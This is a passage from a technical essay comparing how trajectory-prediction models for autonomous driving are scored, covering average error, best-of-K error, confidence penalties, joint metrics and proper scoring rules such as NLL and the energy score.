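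However, errors of the same size can have different consequences on the road. If a prediction is 1.5 metres too far along the lane, the car's predicted speed is slightly wrong, but if it is 1.5 metres too far to the side, it may put the car across a lane marking. Almost all of the 1.54-metre error in Cui and colleagues' single-path model was along the lane. They reported the two directions separately, which distinguishes these errors and still measures both in metres.

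Average error also lets researchers compare very different models, because any predictor can supply a path. This helps explain why RMSE is still standard on motorway datasets. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) reports it on NGSIM and on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, Rao, Wang and colleagues (2025) follow the established practice for each dataset, using RMSE on NGSIM and highD but best-of-K error and miss rate on nuScenes.

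Reported RMSE values do seem more consistent between papers than NLL values. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still uses Deo and Trivedi's rule of scoring the most probable of six manoeuvres. It lists their network's RMSE as 4.53 metres, compared with 4.52 originally, but its NLL as 5.48 instead of 4.22.

Even so, two errors in metres are comparable only if the models had the same inputs and the evaluators used the same definition. The new model in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* has an RMSE of 3.23 metres at 5 seconds, much lower than the errors reported in 2018, but it also receives the autonomous vehicle's own future path. The researchers took that path from the recording, so it may already reflect what the neighbouring drivers did. Definitions also vary. *Reverberation* (2025) observes that most researchers still choose ADE and FDE first, but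 its main text uses "ADE" to mean the error of the closest of K trajectories.

### No choosing afterwards

A stronger argument is that a vehicle cannot wait to find out which of its predictions was right. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, note that most earlier work reports the closest of many samples, even though little information is available in advance to identify it. They therefore also report the average error of all 20 samples. These are their ADE figures for a Honda dataset of mixed traffic, over a 4-second horizon:

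| Model | Closest of 20 samples | Average of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 1.51 m | 2.61 m |
| STAR | 0.90 m | 2.56 m |
| STGAT | 0.74 m | 3.34 m |
| EvolveGraph | 0.58 m | 0.81 m |
| Chen and Wang's model | 0.35 m | 0.56 m |

STGAT ranks third by the error of its closest sample and last by average error. Its developers trained it to minimize the error of the closest of several samples, which encourages scattered predictions.

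STGAT's average error is so high that its distribution is almost certainly much too wide or in the wrong place. Averaging the 20 samples of Chen and Wang's model into one path would give an ADE of 0.56 metres or less, and STGAT's average error is about six times that. A correct distribution can have at most twice the average error of the best single path from the same inputs. Chen and Wang's model also receives the type of each road user, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

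The average error over samples is less useful for comparing two plausible distributions, because it penalises even correct spread. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, Chen and Wang's two additional training techniques reduced the average error from 29.0 to 25.2 pixels but raised the closest-of-20 error from 16.9 to 18.8. They suggest there may be a trade-off between the two. The samples may have become less spread out, but neither measure shows whether the new distribution was closer to the truth. Training directly on the average error of single runs is even riskier, since Zhou and colleagues showed that it removes the randomness altogether.

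The argument also assumes that a planner has to pick one predicted trajectory. A planner can instead check its own path against all of them, weighting each by its probability. This requires the probabilities to be right, which average error does not test.

### When a larger error means a worse model

Developers of stochastic predictors can be too quick to blame a large error on the metric. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested nine predictors on interactions with emergency vehicles. A method that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity had the lowest average RMSE at 5 seconds, 5.56 metres. Deo and Trivedi's network had 8.47 metres, and two other learned models had more than 13 metres. The benchmark follows the NGSIM convention of scoring one path per vehicle, so the learned models' larger errors came from worse predictions in these scenes rather than from random sampling.

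The result of the closest recent repeat of the DESIRE comparison also seems to reflect a weakness in the model more than a penalty for correct spread. In *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model on 4,217 cases from highD, balanced between keeping lane, changing left and changing right. For each case they drew nine trajectories and grouped them into at most three clusters.

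| Prediction scored | ADE | FDE at 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Best point predictor | 0.72 m | 1.80 m |
| Average of nine samples | 1.37 m | 3.84 m |
| Average path of the most likely cluster | 1.43 m | 4.00 m |
| Closest cluster average | 1.33 m | 3.68 m |

Neumeier and colleagues argue that point predictors benefit from aiming at the mean path, whereas their model represents a range of futures. But the average of nine samples also estimates the mean path. If the distribution had the right centre, the error of that average should have been close to that of a good point predictor.

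The small number of samples does not explain the larger error either. In a pilot run, the trajectories had a standard deviation of 4.06 metres at 5 seconds, so averaging nine of them would add 4.06²/9, or about 1.8 square metres, to the squared error. Removing that would only reduce the error from 3.84 metres to about 3.6, still twice the point predictor's.

A likelier cause is that the diffusion model does not receive the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. It receives only the number of a scenario category, one of 256 in the best version, and generates accelerations and turning rates from that. Even the closest cluster, chosen in hindsight, was only 4 centimetres better than the overall average. The model did beat four other point predictors, whose ADE ranged from 2.18 to 2.97 metres, so it was not poor by the standards of the field.

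A stochastic model can also match or beat a deterministic one on average error. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) modified a point predictor to output a range of accelerations and turning rates, which a simple model of vehicle motion converts into positions. The study combined several separately trained copies and scored the average path. On highD, this version was more accurate than the original point predictor. The improvement may come from combining networks, which often reduces error by itself, rather than from modelling uncertainty. Still, the result shows that a developer can provide a distribution without losing accuracy, as long as the evaluator scores its average path.

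### How straight driving hides failures at junctions

The remaining argument for average error is that most driving is easy to predict. In Cui and colleagues' test data, 95% of road users went roughly straight. In such cases, average error penalizes a correct distribution only slightly for its spread, and it measures how well a predictor handles the situations a vehicle meets most often.

This is true, but it also means that the average contains very little information about turns. Cui and colleagues report the errors at 6 seconds separately for each manoeuvre, and state that the other 5% of cases were split evenly between left and right turns. This is enough to rebuild the average for their three-trajectory network:

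| Manoeuvre | Share of cases | Error at 6 s | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 95% | 2.18 m | 2.07 m |
| Left turn | 2.5% | 4.18 m | 0.10 m |
| Right turn | 2.5% | 5.42 m | 0.14 m |
| All | 100% | 2.31 m | 2.31 m |

The error on turns was about twice as large as on straight driving, but turns contributed only a tenth of the average error. If the error on every turn doubled, the average would rise by 0.24 metres, and a 0.25-metre improvement on straight driving would cancel that increase.

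Cui and colleagues met this problem when choosing between two versions of their network. During training, one version identified the closest trajectory by distance, and the other mainly by the angle of its endpoint. With three trajectories, the angle version reduced the error on right turns from 5.42 to 5.17 metres and on left turns from 4.18 to 4.10. Its overall error was slightly higher, at 2.33 metres against 2.31, because it did a little worse on straight driving. They chose the angle version because junctions are critical to safety. Their evidence for it was thin, since with two or four trajectories it did worse on turns as well. But they were right not to base the choice on a 2-centimetre difference in average error.

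The same thing happens on motorways, where the rare events are lane changes. Hasan and colleagues found that lane-keeping largely determines the overall RMSE on NGSIM. Deo and Trivedi's network had an RMSE of 3.87 metres overall and 3.72 when drivers kept their lane, but 5.88 for changes to the left and 7.76 for changes to the right. Hasan and colleagues' model reduced the error on right lane changes by about a metre, to 6.74, but reduced the overall RMSE by only 0.12 metres.

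A model with a lower average error can still have much worse failures. On nuScenes, Rao and colleagues compared models on the 1% of cases that each one predicted worst, measuring error by the closest of five predicted trajectories. MTR had the lowest ADE over all cases, at 1.15 metres, against 1.18 for their own model. On the worst 1%, MTR's error was 7.84 metres and their model's was 6.21. Those cases add only about 0.06 metres to their model's overall average. The worst cases differ from model to model, so these results don't compare the models on the same difficult scenes.

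*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors tend to form two groups, one low and one high. For one model, the high-error group made up 5.9% of cases on NGSIM and 32.6% on nuScenes, so how much an average hides depends heavily on the dataset.

Reporting the error for each manoeuvre separately, or balancing the test set as Neumeier and colleagues did, makes errors on turns and lane changes visible, but both methods reintroduce hindsight by sorting cases by what the driver eventually did. At the junction with the 70/30 split, a model that always predicts a turn has no error among the drivers who turned, although it is wrong about everyone else. A balanced test set has a similar flaw, because it favours models that predict lane changes far more often than drivers make them.

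Grouping cases by what was known at the time of the prediction is safer, for example by including every vehicle that approaches a junction, whatever it does next. This keeps straight roads from dominating the result, without giving a better score to a model that exaggerates the chance of a turn. Within that group, however, predicting "always straight" still gives a lower average error than predicting the correct distribution.

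## The case for scoring the best of several guesses

Average error penalises a model for predicting manoeuvres that a driver could have made but didn't. If a driver goes straight at a junction but could reasonably have turned, a model that predicted both manoeuvres made no mistake, and the unused turn should not count against it. Best-of-K scoring therefore accepts K trajectories per vehicle and measures only the error of the closest one. Thiede and Brahma (2019) report in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that the developers of Social-GAN, a pedestrian model, and many who followed them used this reasoning to argue that the closest sample is a better test than average displacement error when several futures are possible.

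Average error gives developers little reason to add manoeuvres. Biktairov, Stebelev and colleagues (2020) increased the number of modes in *PRANK*, a predictor from Yandex's self-driving group, from one to five. The ADE of its single summary path hardly changed, going from 1.302 to 1.309 metres. But the log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed, improved from −2.12 to −1.56, meaning that the extra modes made the distribution fit real driving much better.

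A vehicle's predictions also need to include the real future, because its planner cannot allow for a manoeuvre that is missing from them. Best-of-K error tests this directly, but it tests almost nothing else.

### The metrics and the benchmarks that use them

The two basic measures, minADE and minFDE, are the smallest ADE and the smallest FDE among the K trajectories. The miss rate is the share of cases in which all K endpoints are further than a set distance from the actual endpoint. On Argoverse, a family of US driving datasets, that distance is 2 metres.

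Brier-minFDE adds a penalty for low confidence. If p is the probability that the model gave to the trajectory with the closest endpoint, then:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

The penalty is 0 if the model was certain of that trajectory and 1 if it gave it no chance at all.

Soft mAP is a version of mean average precision (mAP), a score from object detection in images. A prediction counts as a match if it falls inside a window around the vehicle's actual position, with separate limits for error along the direction of travel and error to the side. The evaluator sorts the predictions for all vehicles by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of predictions so far that match, and recall is the share of vehicles matched so far. Average precision summarises the precision over all levels of recall. The evaluator calculates it separately for each shape of recorded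 path, such as straight or left turn, and averages the results. A second matching prediction for the same vehicle counts as a false alarm in ordinary mAP but is ignored in soft mAP.

| Benchmark | Trajectories allowed | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 6 | Brier-minFDE for ranking; also minADE, minFDE and miss rate |
| Waymo | 6 | Soft mAP for ranking, then miss rate |
| nuScenes | 5 | minADE and miss rate; also the FDE of the most probable trajectory |

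Argoverse 2 officially ranks entries by Brier-minFDE, according to *TENET* (2022), an early winner on the benchmark, and *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) still orders its results by that metric. Waymo's motion prediction challenge averages Soft mAP over predictions 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead. Its interaction prediction challenge, which covers pairs of road users, ranked entries by ordinary mAP in 2021 and by Soft mAP when it ran again in 2025.

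### Six guesses at the junction

At the junction where 70% of drivers go straight and 30% turn, suppose a model draws K endpoints at random and gives the turn a probability q. The closest draw is wrong only if every draw is wrong. This happens with probability q^K when the driver goes straight and (1 − q)^K when the driver turns. Since the two endpoints are 10 metres apart, the expected best-of-K error in metres is:

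10 × [0.7 × q^K + 0.3 × (1 − q)^K]

| Draws | Correct forecast (70/30) | False forecast (50/50) | Forecast with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 100/0, at 3.0 m |
| 2 | 2.1 m | 2.5 m | 70/30, at 2.1 m |
| 3 | 1.22 m | 1.25 m | 60/40, at 1.10 m |
| 6 | 0.36 m | 0.16 m | 54/46, at 0.14 m |

With six draws, the correct forecast has more than twice the error of one that treats the two manoeuvres as equally likely. Its six draws almost always include "straight", but they leave out the turn 12% of the time. Raising the probability of a turn reduces those failures, and the draws still rarely miss "straight". The miss rate, calculated the same way, is 3.6% for the correct forecast and 1.6% for the equal-odds forecast.

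Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that, for any K above 1, the best ratio of turns to straight paths is (3/7)^(1/(K − 1)). For K = 2 this is 3/7, the true ratio. As the number of draws, K, grows, the ratio approaches 1, so the best-scoring forecast approaches 50/50 whatever share of drivers actually turn, even if it is only 1%.

A model that lists its candidate paths instead of sampling them can output one straight path and one turn, and its minADE and minFDE are then zero for every driver. Its probabilities have no effect on either measure, so it scores zero even if it gives the turn a probability of one in a thousand. Best-of-K error therefore does not penalise the model for including the manoeuvre the driver didn't make, as its supporters want, but it also does not distinguish a common manoeuvre from a very rare one.

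### How the best-scoring spread depends on K

The same dependence on K appears when outcomes vary smoothly. Zhou and colleagues worked out which spread gives the lowest expected squared error for the closest of K samples, when both the forecast and reality are bell-shaped and have the same centre. For a single number with a true standard deviation of 1, these are the best-scoring spreads:

| Samples | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
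|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.275 | 1.325 | 1.73 |

The best-scoring forecast is much too narrow with two samples and too wide with 20. With five, its width is nearly right, but at the junction five samples favour a 55/45 split over the true 70/30. Drivers show both kinds of uncertainty at once, and the number of samples that suits one is wrong for the other, so the result for width does not justify choosing K = 5.

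Increasing the number of samples, K, changes which forecast wins, when it should only make the evaluation more precise. A developer who raises K from 6 to 20 is therefore setting a different target. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to a method for fitting car-following models that keeps the closest simulated run. An earlier test of the method had recovered the correct parameters, but it used a single value of K and searched a grid of parameter values that included the correct ones.

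Thiede and Brahma analysed training on the error of the closest sample, which they call the variety loss. Their main result is that, with many samples, the density that minimises this loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the true one. The reason is easiest to follow when the prediction is a single number. Let p be the true density at some point and f the model's density there. With K samples, the typical distance from that point to the nearest sample is proportional to 1/(K × f). The expected error is therefore proportional to the total of p/f over all outcomes. Since f must add up to 1, this total is lowest when f is proportional to √p.

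Taking the square root raises the density of rare outcomes relative to common ones, so a ratio of 1 to 100 becomes 1 to 10. If real behaviour forms two well-separated bell-shaped clusters of equal width, with weights of 70% and 30%, the best-scoring forecast has weights of about 60% and 40%, and each cluster is 41% too wide. In the earlier junction example, the best-scoring forecast is 50/50 because the outcomes are exact points, and once one draw hits a point, more draws there don't improve the score.

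Thiede and Brahma state the square-root rule for any number of dimensions but prove it only for one. Extending the argument to more dimensions gives a weaker effect. In d dimensions, the gap to the nearest sample is proportional to (K × f)^(−1/d), so the best-scoring density is proportional to p raised to the power d/(d + 1). That power is 1/2 (the square root) for a single number, 2/3 for a position on the road, and close to 1 for a long list of coordinates. In Zhou and colleagues' limit for squared error, the best-scoring spread likewise falls from 73% too wide for a single number to 0.08% too wide for a trajectory of 1,200 independent values.

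Reaching that limit requires an enormous number of samples. For the 1,200-value trajectory, Zhou and colleagues found that the best-scoring spread more than doubled as K rose from 10 to 2,000. If it keeps rising towards a limit almost equal to the true spread, it must be less than half the true spread when K is 10. Best-of-K scoring can therefore favour forecasts that are too narrow as well as too wide. Positions along a real path are closely related, so real trajectories probably behave as if they had far fewer than 1,200 dimensions, and it is hard to predict which error will dominate. In Thiede and Brahma's own ten-dimensional experiment, the scoring favoured a very wide forecast even with few samples, which is difficult to reconcile with either calculation.

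Their test on real traffic suggests that a model trained this way spreads its predictions too widely. They trained a network on NGSIM data from the I-80 freeway, scoring the closest of 100 samples, and turned its predictions into a density for each time step. They then raised that density to various powers to see which fitted the recorded positions best. The best single power was 2.00, which exactly undoes a square root. On held-out data, this correction improved the log-likelihood at 4.8 seconds from −5.50 to −5.12, so the recorded positions received about 46% more density.

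The exact match with theory may be partly luck. Each predicted trajectory had six coordinates, for which the extended formula implies a correction of only about 1.2. Sharpening would also help to undo the blur introduced by turning samples into a smooth density. On a pedestrian dataset, the correction helped for the first two time steps but failed from the third onwards. The evidence that the predictions are too spread out is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square-root relationship.

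### Training only the closest trajectory

Developers of models that list their candidate trajectories use a related method, winner-takes-all training, which corrects only the candidate closest to the actual trajectory. Cui and colleagues trained their 2018 network this way. SHARP uses the same method and also trains its model to give the closest candidate the highest probability.

Scoring only the best guess can work very well at the junction. If the model predicts two trajectories, training leads one to go straight and the other to turn. The first is closest for 70% of drivers and the second for 30%, so a model that learns how often each is closest also learns the correct probabilities.

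The result is harder to interpret when a model has more trajectories than there are manoeuvres. The trajectories then divide up the range of outcomes, and each moves towards the middle of the cases where it is closest. Training does not correct the path of a trajectory that is never closest. Some trajectories may differ only in speed. Three trajectories for going straight and three for turning do not mean that the manoeuvres are equally likely, so anyone using the list also needs the probabilities.

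A model with good coverage can also assign the highest probability to an inaccurate trajectory. In the nuScenes results that Prutsch and colleagues list for 11 models, Goal-LBP has the lowest minADE over five trajectories, at 1.02 metres, but its most probable trajectory ends 9.20 metres from the actual endpoint on average, the worst figure of the 11. SHARP has a higher minADE, at 1.13 metres, but a corresponding endpoint error of 6.02 metres, so a developer who looked only at minADE would choose Goal-LBP.

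### The trajectories that nobody scores

With K = 20, nineteen of the trajectories predicted for each vehicle have no effect on the score. *Social-Implicit* (Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues) illustrates the problem with two sets of predictions. One set surrounds the actual path, while most of the other lies well away from it. Both contain the same closest trajectory, so they have the same best-of-K ADE and FDE. The paper also tests what happens when the predicted distribution is shifted, and concludes that the two measures respond too little. A large enough shift would move the closest sample too, so this weakness matters most when forecasts are wide and K is large.

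Mohamed and colleagues found that leading models differed by only about 1 centimetre of ADE on ETH and UCY, two small pedestrian datasets. Because the samples are random, a developer could repeat the evaluation a few times and report a run that beats a rival by that much.

They propose two other measures, which they average to rank models. The first is the distance from the actual position to the centre of the forecast, in units of the forecast's spread. This alone would reward vague forecasts. In their example, the same point is 3.00 units from the centre of a narrow forecast but only 0.55 from the centre of a much wider one. So the second measure is the forecast's variance in its widest direction.

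The combined score takes every sample into account, but it has a new bias against spread. Suppose real positions form a circular bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a forecast has the correct centre. The score is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation is about 1.4 metres. This is because the second measure is the variance, which grows with the square of the standard deviation, while the benefit of a wider forecast shrinks. The score therefore favours forecasts that are far too confident when drivers are hard to predict.

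*CRITERIA* (Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2023) examines whether predicted trajectories are diverse and whether they are admissible, meaning that a vehicle could reasonably follow them. minFDE measures neither property. The paper compares five predictors on about 39,000 scenes from the first Argoverse dataset. HiVT was the most accurate but did not rank first for diversity or admissibility. TNT was the least accurate, with a minFDE of 1.73 metres, but ranked high on both.

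To count as admissible, a trajectory had to stay on the road, point within 90 degrees of the lane's direction, and have an acceleration between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared. In averages that gave difficult scenes more weight, about 86% of TNT's trajectories passed, as did 83% of those from another model, LaneGCN. An older test had passed 99% of each model's trajectories, but it checks only that a trajectory stays on the drivable surface, so it accepts paths into oncoming traffic.

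The range of accelerations is too strict for some purposes, though. A driver braking hard to avoid a collision decelerates at much more than 2 metres per second squared, so a model that correctly predicts an emergency stop fails the test.

Chen and colleagues also showed that measures of diversity can mislead. TNT's predictions were almost three times as diverse as LaneGCN's when measured by the distance between endpoints, but only 20% more diverse by the angle between them and slightly less diverse by variation in speed. TNT tends to predict longer trajectories, which puts the endpoints further apart even if the manoeuvres are no more varied. Greater diversity is also useful only where drivers have options. A model that fans out its predictions on an empty straight road would score well on diversity, even though no driver could make the turns it predicts.

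### Futures that cannot happen together

Choosing the closest trajectory separately for each vehicle can also hide mistakes about how vehicles interact. Suppose two cars approach a point where their lanes merge. In the recording, car A goes first and car B yields. A model predicts one future in which both cars go and collide, and another in which both yield and come to a standstill. Car A's closest trajectory comes from the first future and car B's from the second, so both errors are zero, even though the model never predicted that one car would go and the other would yield.

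Joint metrics remove this false credit. The evaluator calculates the error over all the vehicles in each predicted future, then chooses one future for the whole scene. If going and yielding lead to positions 10 metres apart, each of the model's futures is right about one car and 10 metres wrong about the other, so its joint error is 5 metres per car. Waymo introduced joint versions of minADE, minFDE and miss rate with its motion dataset. In its challenge for pairs, a joint prediction matches only if both road users fall within their windows, according to Waymo's *interaction prediction* explanation of the scoring.

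A prediction can have a low joint error in metres and still be wrong about which vehicle goes first. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Delft University of Technology, tested this on nuScenes. The researchers looked for pairs of vehicles that start on different paths and later use the same stretch of road within 6 seconds of each other. Only 351 of 16,756 possible pairs (2.1%) qualified, and 41 of these were in the test set.

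For each pair and time step, the researchers kept the vehicles on their recorded paths and simulated the first car accelerating while the second braked, then the reverse. An order, meaning which car went first, was feasible if it avoided a collision at accelerations typical of comfortable driving. They counted mode collapse when at least one feasible order was missing from all of the model's predictions. They stopped checking once only one order remained possible.

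They compared AgentFormer, which predicts five joint futures, with two reference models. One assumed that each vehicle keeps its current speed and heading. The other, an "oracle", knew the vehicles' future paths but not their speeds, and tried to cover every feasible order. All the figures below are for a 6-second horizon:

| Model | Most probable order correct | Actual order among the predictions | Mode collapse | Joint minADE |
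|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 2.86 m |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 3.64 m |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 3.56 m |

AgentFormer had the lowest joint minADE by a wide margin, although it left out a feasible order in 70% of time steps. The oracle always included the order that actually occurred, but its joint error was 0.70 metres larger. Hugenholtz and colleagues conclude that the joint distance measures do not necessarily capture how well a model predicts interactions.

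The first three columns cover only the 41 interacting pairs, while the joint errors come from all scenes and time steps in the validation data, which weakens the contrast between them. AgentFormer could be better in scenes where nobody has to yield, which are the large majority, and this alone could produce the difference. Showing that the joint metric ranks models wrongly on interactions would require calculating it on the same 41 pairs.

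A collapse rate of 70% also overstates the danger. It counts every order that was physically possible, including ones that drivers had practically ruled out by slowing down or speeding up. This is partly why AgentFormer's collapse rate rose as the vehicles got closer to the point of no return. It is more worrying that, for two of the 41 pairs (4.9%), none of AgentFormer's five predicted futures contained the correct order, even at the last moment when both orders were still possible. But two pairs are too few to estimate a rate.

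The results also support making multiple predictions. AgentFormer's most probable future gave the right order less often than extending each vehicle's current motion did, but its full set of five included the right order almost nine percentage points more often. Best-of-K scoring rightly credits that coverage, even if it exaggerates how well the model represents the interaction.

### Confidence penalties, windows and joint scores

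Brier-minFDE partly fixes this problem by adding a penalty that depends on the probabilities a model assigns. For the model that lists both endpoints at the junction, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it gives the true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to each. The true probabilities minimize the expected penalty, so estimating them accurately now improves the model's expected score.

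This no longer holds with more than two candidates. Suppose the true chances are 0.6 for going straight, 0.3 for turning left and 0.1 for braking, and the model lists one exact trajectory for each. If it reports these probabilities, its expected penalty is 0.324. If it raises the first two to 2/3 and 1/3 and lowers braking to zero, the penalty falls to 0.300. Brier-minFDE can therefore reward a model for ruling out an uncommon manoeuvre, because it uses only the closest trajectory's probability. The original Brier score, a measure for probability forecasts, avoids this because it also squares the errors in the probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen.

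The penalty is also small, as it can never exceed 1 and the evaluator adds it directly to an error in metres. Complete confidence in the wrong manoeuvre costs no more than an endpoint that is 1 metre further away. On Argoverse 2, the penalties can be worked out from the scores that Prutsch and colleagues list for published models:

| Model | minFDE | Brier-minFDE | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR++ | 1.37 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
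| QCNet | 1.29 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| DeMo | 1.17 | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| SHARP | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.64 |

A model that gave each of its six trajectories a probability of one sixth would have a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.69. The penalties of the two top-ranked models, SHARP and DeMo, are barely lower. MTR++ gives a much higher probability to the trajectory that turns out to be closest, but its endpoints are about 0.2 metres less accurate and it ranks lower. DeMo has a lower minFDE than SHARP, but SHARP ranks first because its total is lower once the confidence penalty is added. These differences are only 1 or 2 centimetres, so they are weak evidence of which model is better.

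A model can receive high penalties even when its probabilities are correct. If its six trajectories are slight variations on one manoeuvre, each may really have about a one-in-six chance of being closest. Another weakness of the penalty, then, is that it depends on how finely a model divides each manoeuvre. A model that gives one straight path a probability of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 when the driver goes straight. If it splits the 0.7 equally between a fast and a slow version, the penalty rises to 0.42, although the model gives the manoeuvre the same total probability.

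The penalty adds even less to the joint version of the benchmark. Prutsch and colleagues compare six models on that version, and five of them have penalties of 0.69 or 0.70, which is what equal probabilities would give. Only SHARP does better, at 0.65. For the other five, the ranking score amounts to the joint endpoint error plus a constant.

Soft mAP depends more on confidence, because confident predictions outside the window directly lower precision. Any position within the window counts equally, so a small gain in metres cannot outweigh a wrong manoeuvre. Averaging over path shapes gives turns far more weight than their frequency would, so straight driving does not dominate the result.

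However, it tests the order of the confidences more than their values. Waymo explains that only their relative ranking matters and that they need not add up to 1. If a model halved every confidence, its score would stay the same, but a planner that weighs collision risk would reach very different conclusions.

Grouping by the recorded path also brings back the hindsight problem of balanced test sets. In a test made up entirely of visits to the 70/30 junction, the correct forecast gives "straight" a confidence of 0.7 and "turn" 0.3. Among drivers who went straight, every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, so average precision is 1. Among drivers who turned, every wrong prediction ranks above every correct one, so average precision is 0.5, and the mean of the two groups is 0.75. A model that reverses the two confidences gets 0.5 and 1, so its mean is the same. A real test includes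 many kinds of scene, so a model still gains by being more confident where it is more likely to be right, but the score does not ensure that its probabilities match how often drivers turn.

Joint scoring corrects a real error and is workable for two vehicles, but larger scenes are harder because the number of combinations multiplies. If each of three cars has three options, there are 27 joint futures, and a model limited to six predictions must leave out most of them. Even the Delft oracle, designed to cover every feasible order, missed some in 18.6% of time steps because it could output only five futures. With a fixed K, a joint score in a busy scene therefore depends on which combinations a model lists as well as on how well it predicts each driver.

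## The case for scoring the whole distribution

At the 70/30 junction, average error is lowest for a model that leaves out the turn, and best-of-six error is lowest for a model that makes the turn almost as likely as going straight. Neither score rewards predicting the true proportions. A third group of researchers therefore wants to score the whole predicted distribution, using scores that are best when the predicted proportions match the true ones.

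### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a predicted distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which became a journal article in 2007, define the useful rules by the incentive they give a forecaster. Suppose outcomes follow a distribution Q, and the forecaster may report any distribution P. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty of reporting P. The rule is proper if, for every P and Q:

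S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule, no false report has a lower average penalty than the true distribution. Under a strictly proper rule, every false report has a higher one. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.)

The average error of a random sample is not a proper score, because a forecast of "always straight" scores better than the true distribution. The squared error of the mean path is not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right mean scores equally well.

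Under a proper score, no forecast beats the true distribution on average, but another forecast can beat it in a single scene. For example, a model that always predicts "straight" gets a perfect score whenever the driver goes straight. Zhou and colleagues add that a proper score cannot help a model that is unable to represent the true distribution, and that a small dataset may not be enough to distinguish two similar distributions.

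Gneiting and Raftery also give two warnings that apply to leaderboards. Average scores can be compared only if they were computed on the same set of situations, because some situations are harder to predict than others. And turning a proper score into a percentage improvement over a reference forecast generally makes it improper.

### Negative log-likelihood

The best-known strictly proper score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to what happened. If a model gives the turn a probability q, its expected NLL at the junction is:

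−0.7 × ln(1 − q) − 0.3 × ln(q)

The expected log loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.3. It rises to 0.69 for a model that splits the probability evenly and to 0.76 for one that gives the turn 10%. For "always straight" it is infinite, because three in ten drivers turn and the model gives turning zero probability.

For a continuous quantity, such as how far along the lane a car will be, the formula for a bell-shaped forecast shows what the score balances. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and outcome x, Gneiting gives the penalty as:

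½ × ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows as the forecast gets wider. The second is the squared error relative to the forecast's width, so a 4-metre miss adds little to the score if the forecast was wide and a lot if it was narrow.

### The energy score

Many stochastic predictors can produce samples but cannot calculate a density. For these, the usual strictly proper choice is the energy score. Let X and X′ be two independent samples from the model and y the actual trajectory:

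energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ × E‖X − X′‖

The first term is the average error of a sample, which penalises spread. The second subtracts half of the samples' average distance from one another, which gives credit for spread. At the junction, a model that gives the turn a probability q has an average sample error of 3 + 4q metres, and its samples are on average 20q(1 − q) metres apart. Its expected energy score is therefore:

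3 + 4q − 10q(1 − q) = 2.1 + 10 × (q − 0.3)²

The lowest possible value is 2.1 metres, at the true probability. The mean point has no spread, so it earns no credit.

| Forecast | Average sample error | Half the mutual distance | Energy score | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (70/30) | 4.2 m | 2.1 m | 2.1 m | 0.61 |
| Even split (50/50) | 5.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.69 |
| Turn understated (90/10) | 3.4 m | 0.9 m | 2.5 m | 0.76 |
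| Always straight | 3.0 m | 0 | 3.0 m | infinite |
| Mean point | 4.2 m | 0 | 4.2 m | infinite |

Even a perfect forecast scores above zero when drivers vary. Its energy score is, on average, half the mean distance between the paths two drivers would take in the same situation, so the score, like average error, is higher where drivers are less predictable. A point predictor's forecast has no spread, so its energy score is the distance between the predicted path and the outcome. A single path and a set of samples can therefore appear in the same table, both scored in metres.

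*ESP* (2026), a method for generating actions in a single step, uses a general form of the score that raises the distances to a power β between 0 and 2. At β = 2, the spread terms cancel, leaving only the squared error of the mean path, which does not measure whether the spread is right.

In *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi and Kull proposed the energy score for trajectory prediction and tested it on artificial paths whose true distribution they knew. They generated 1,000 paths and compared each with 500 samples from a forecast, varying first the forecast's mean and then its spread. Most of the measures they tried detected a wrong mean. But when the spread was wrong, ADE and FDE gave better scores to forecasts that were too narrow, and their best-of-K versions were also unreliable. The energy score was lowest at or very near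 the true spread.

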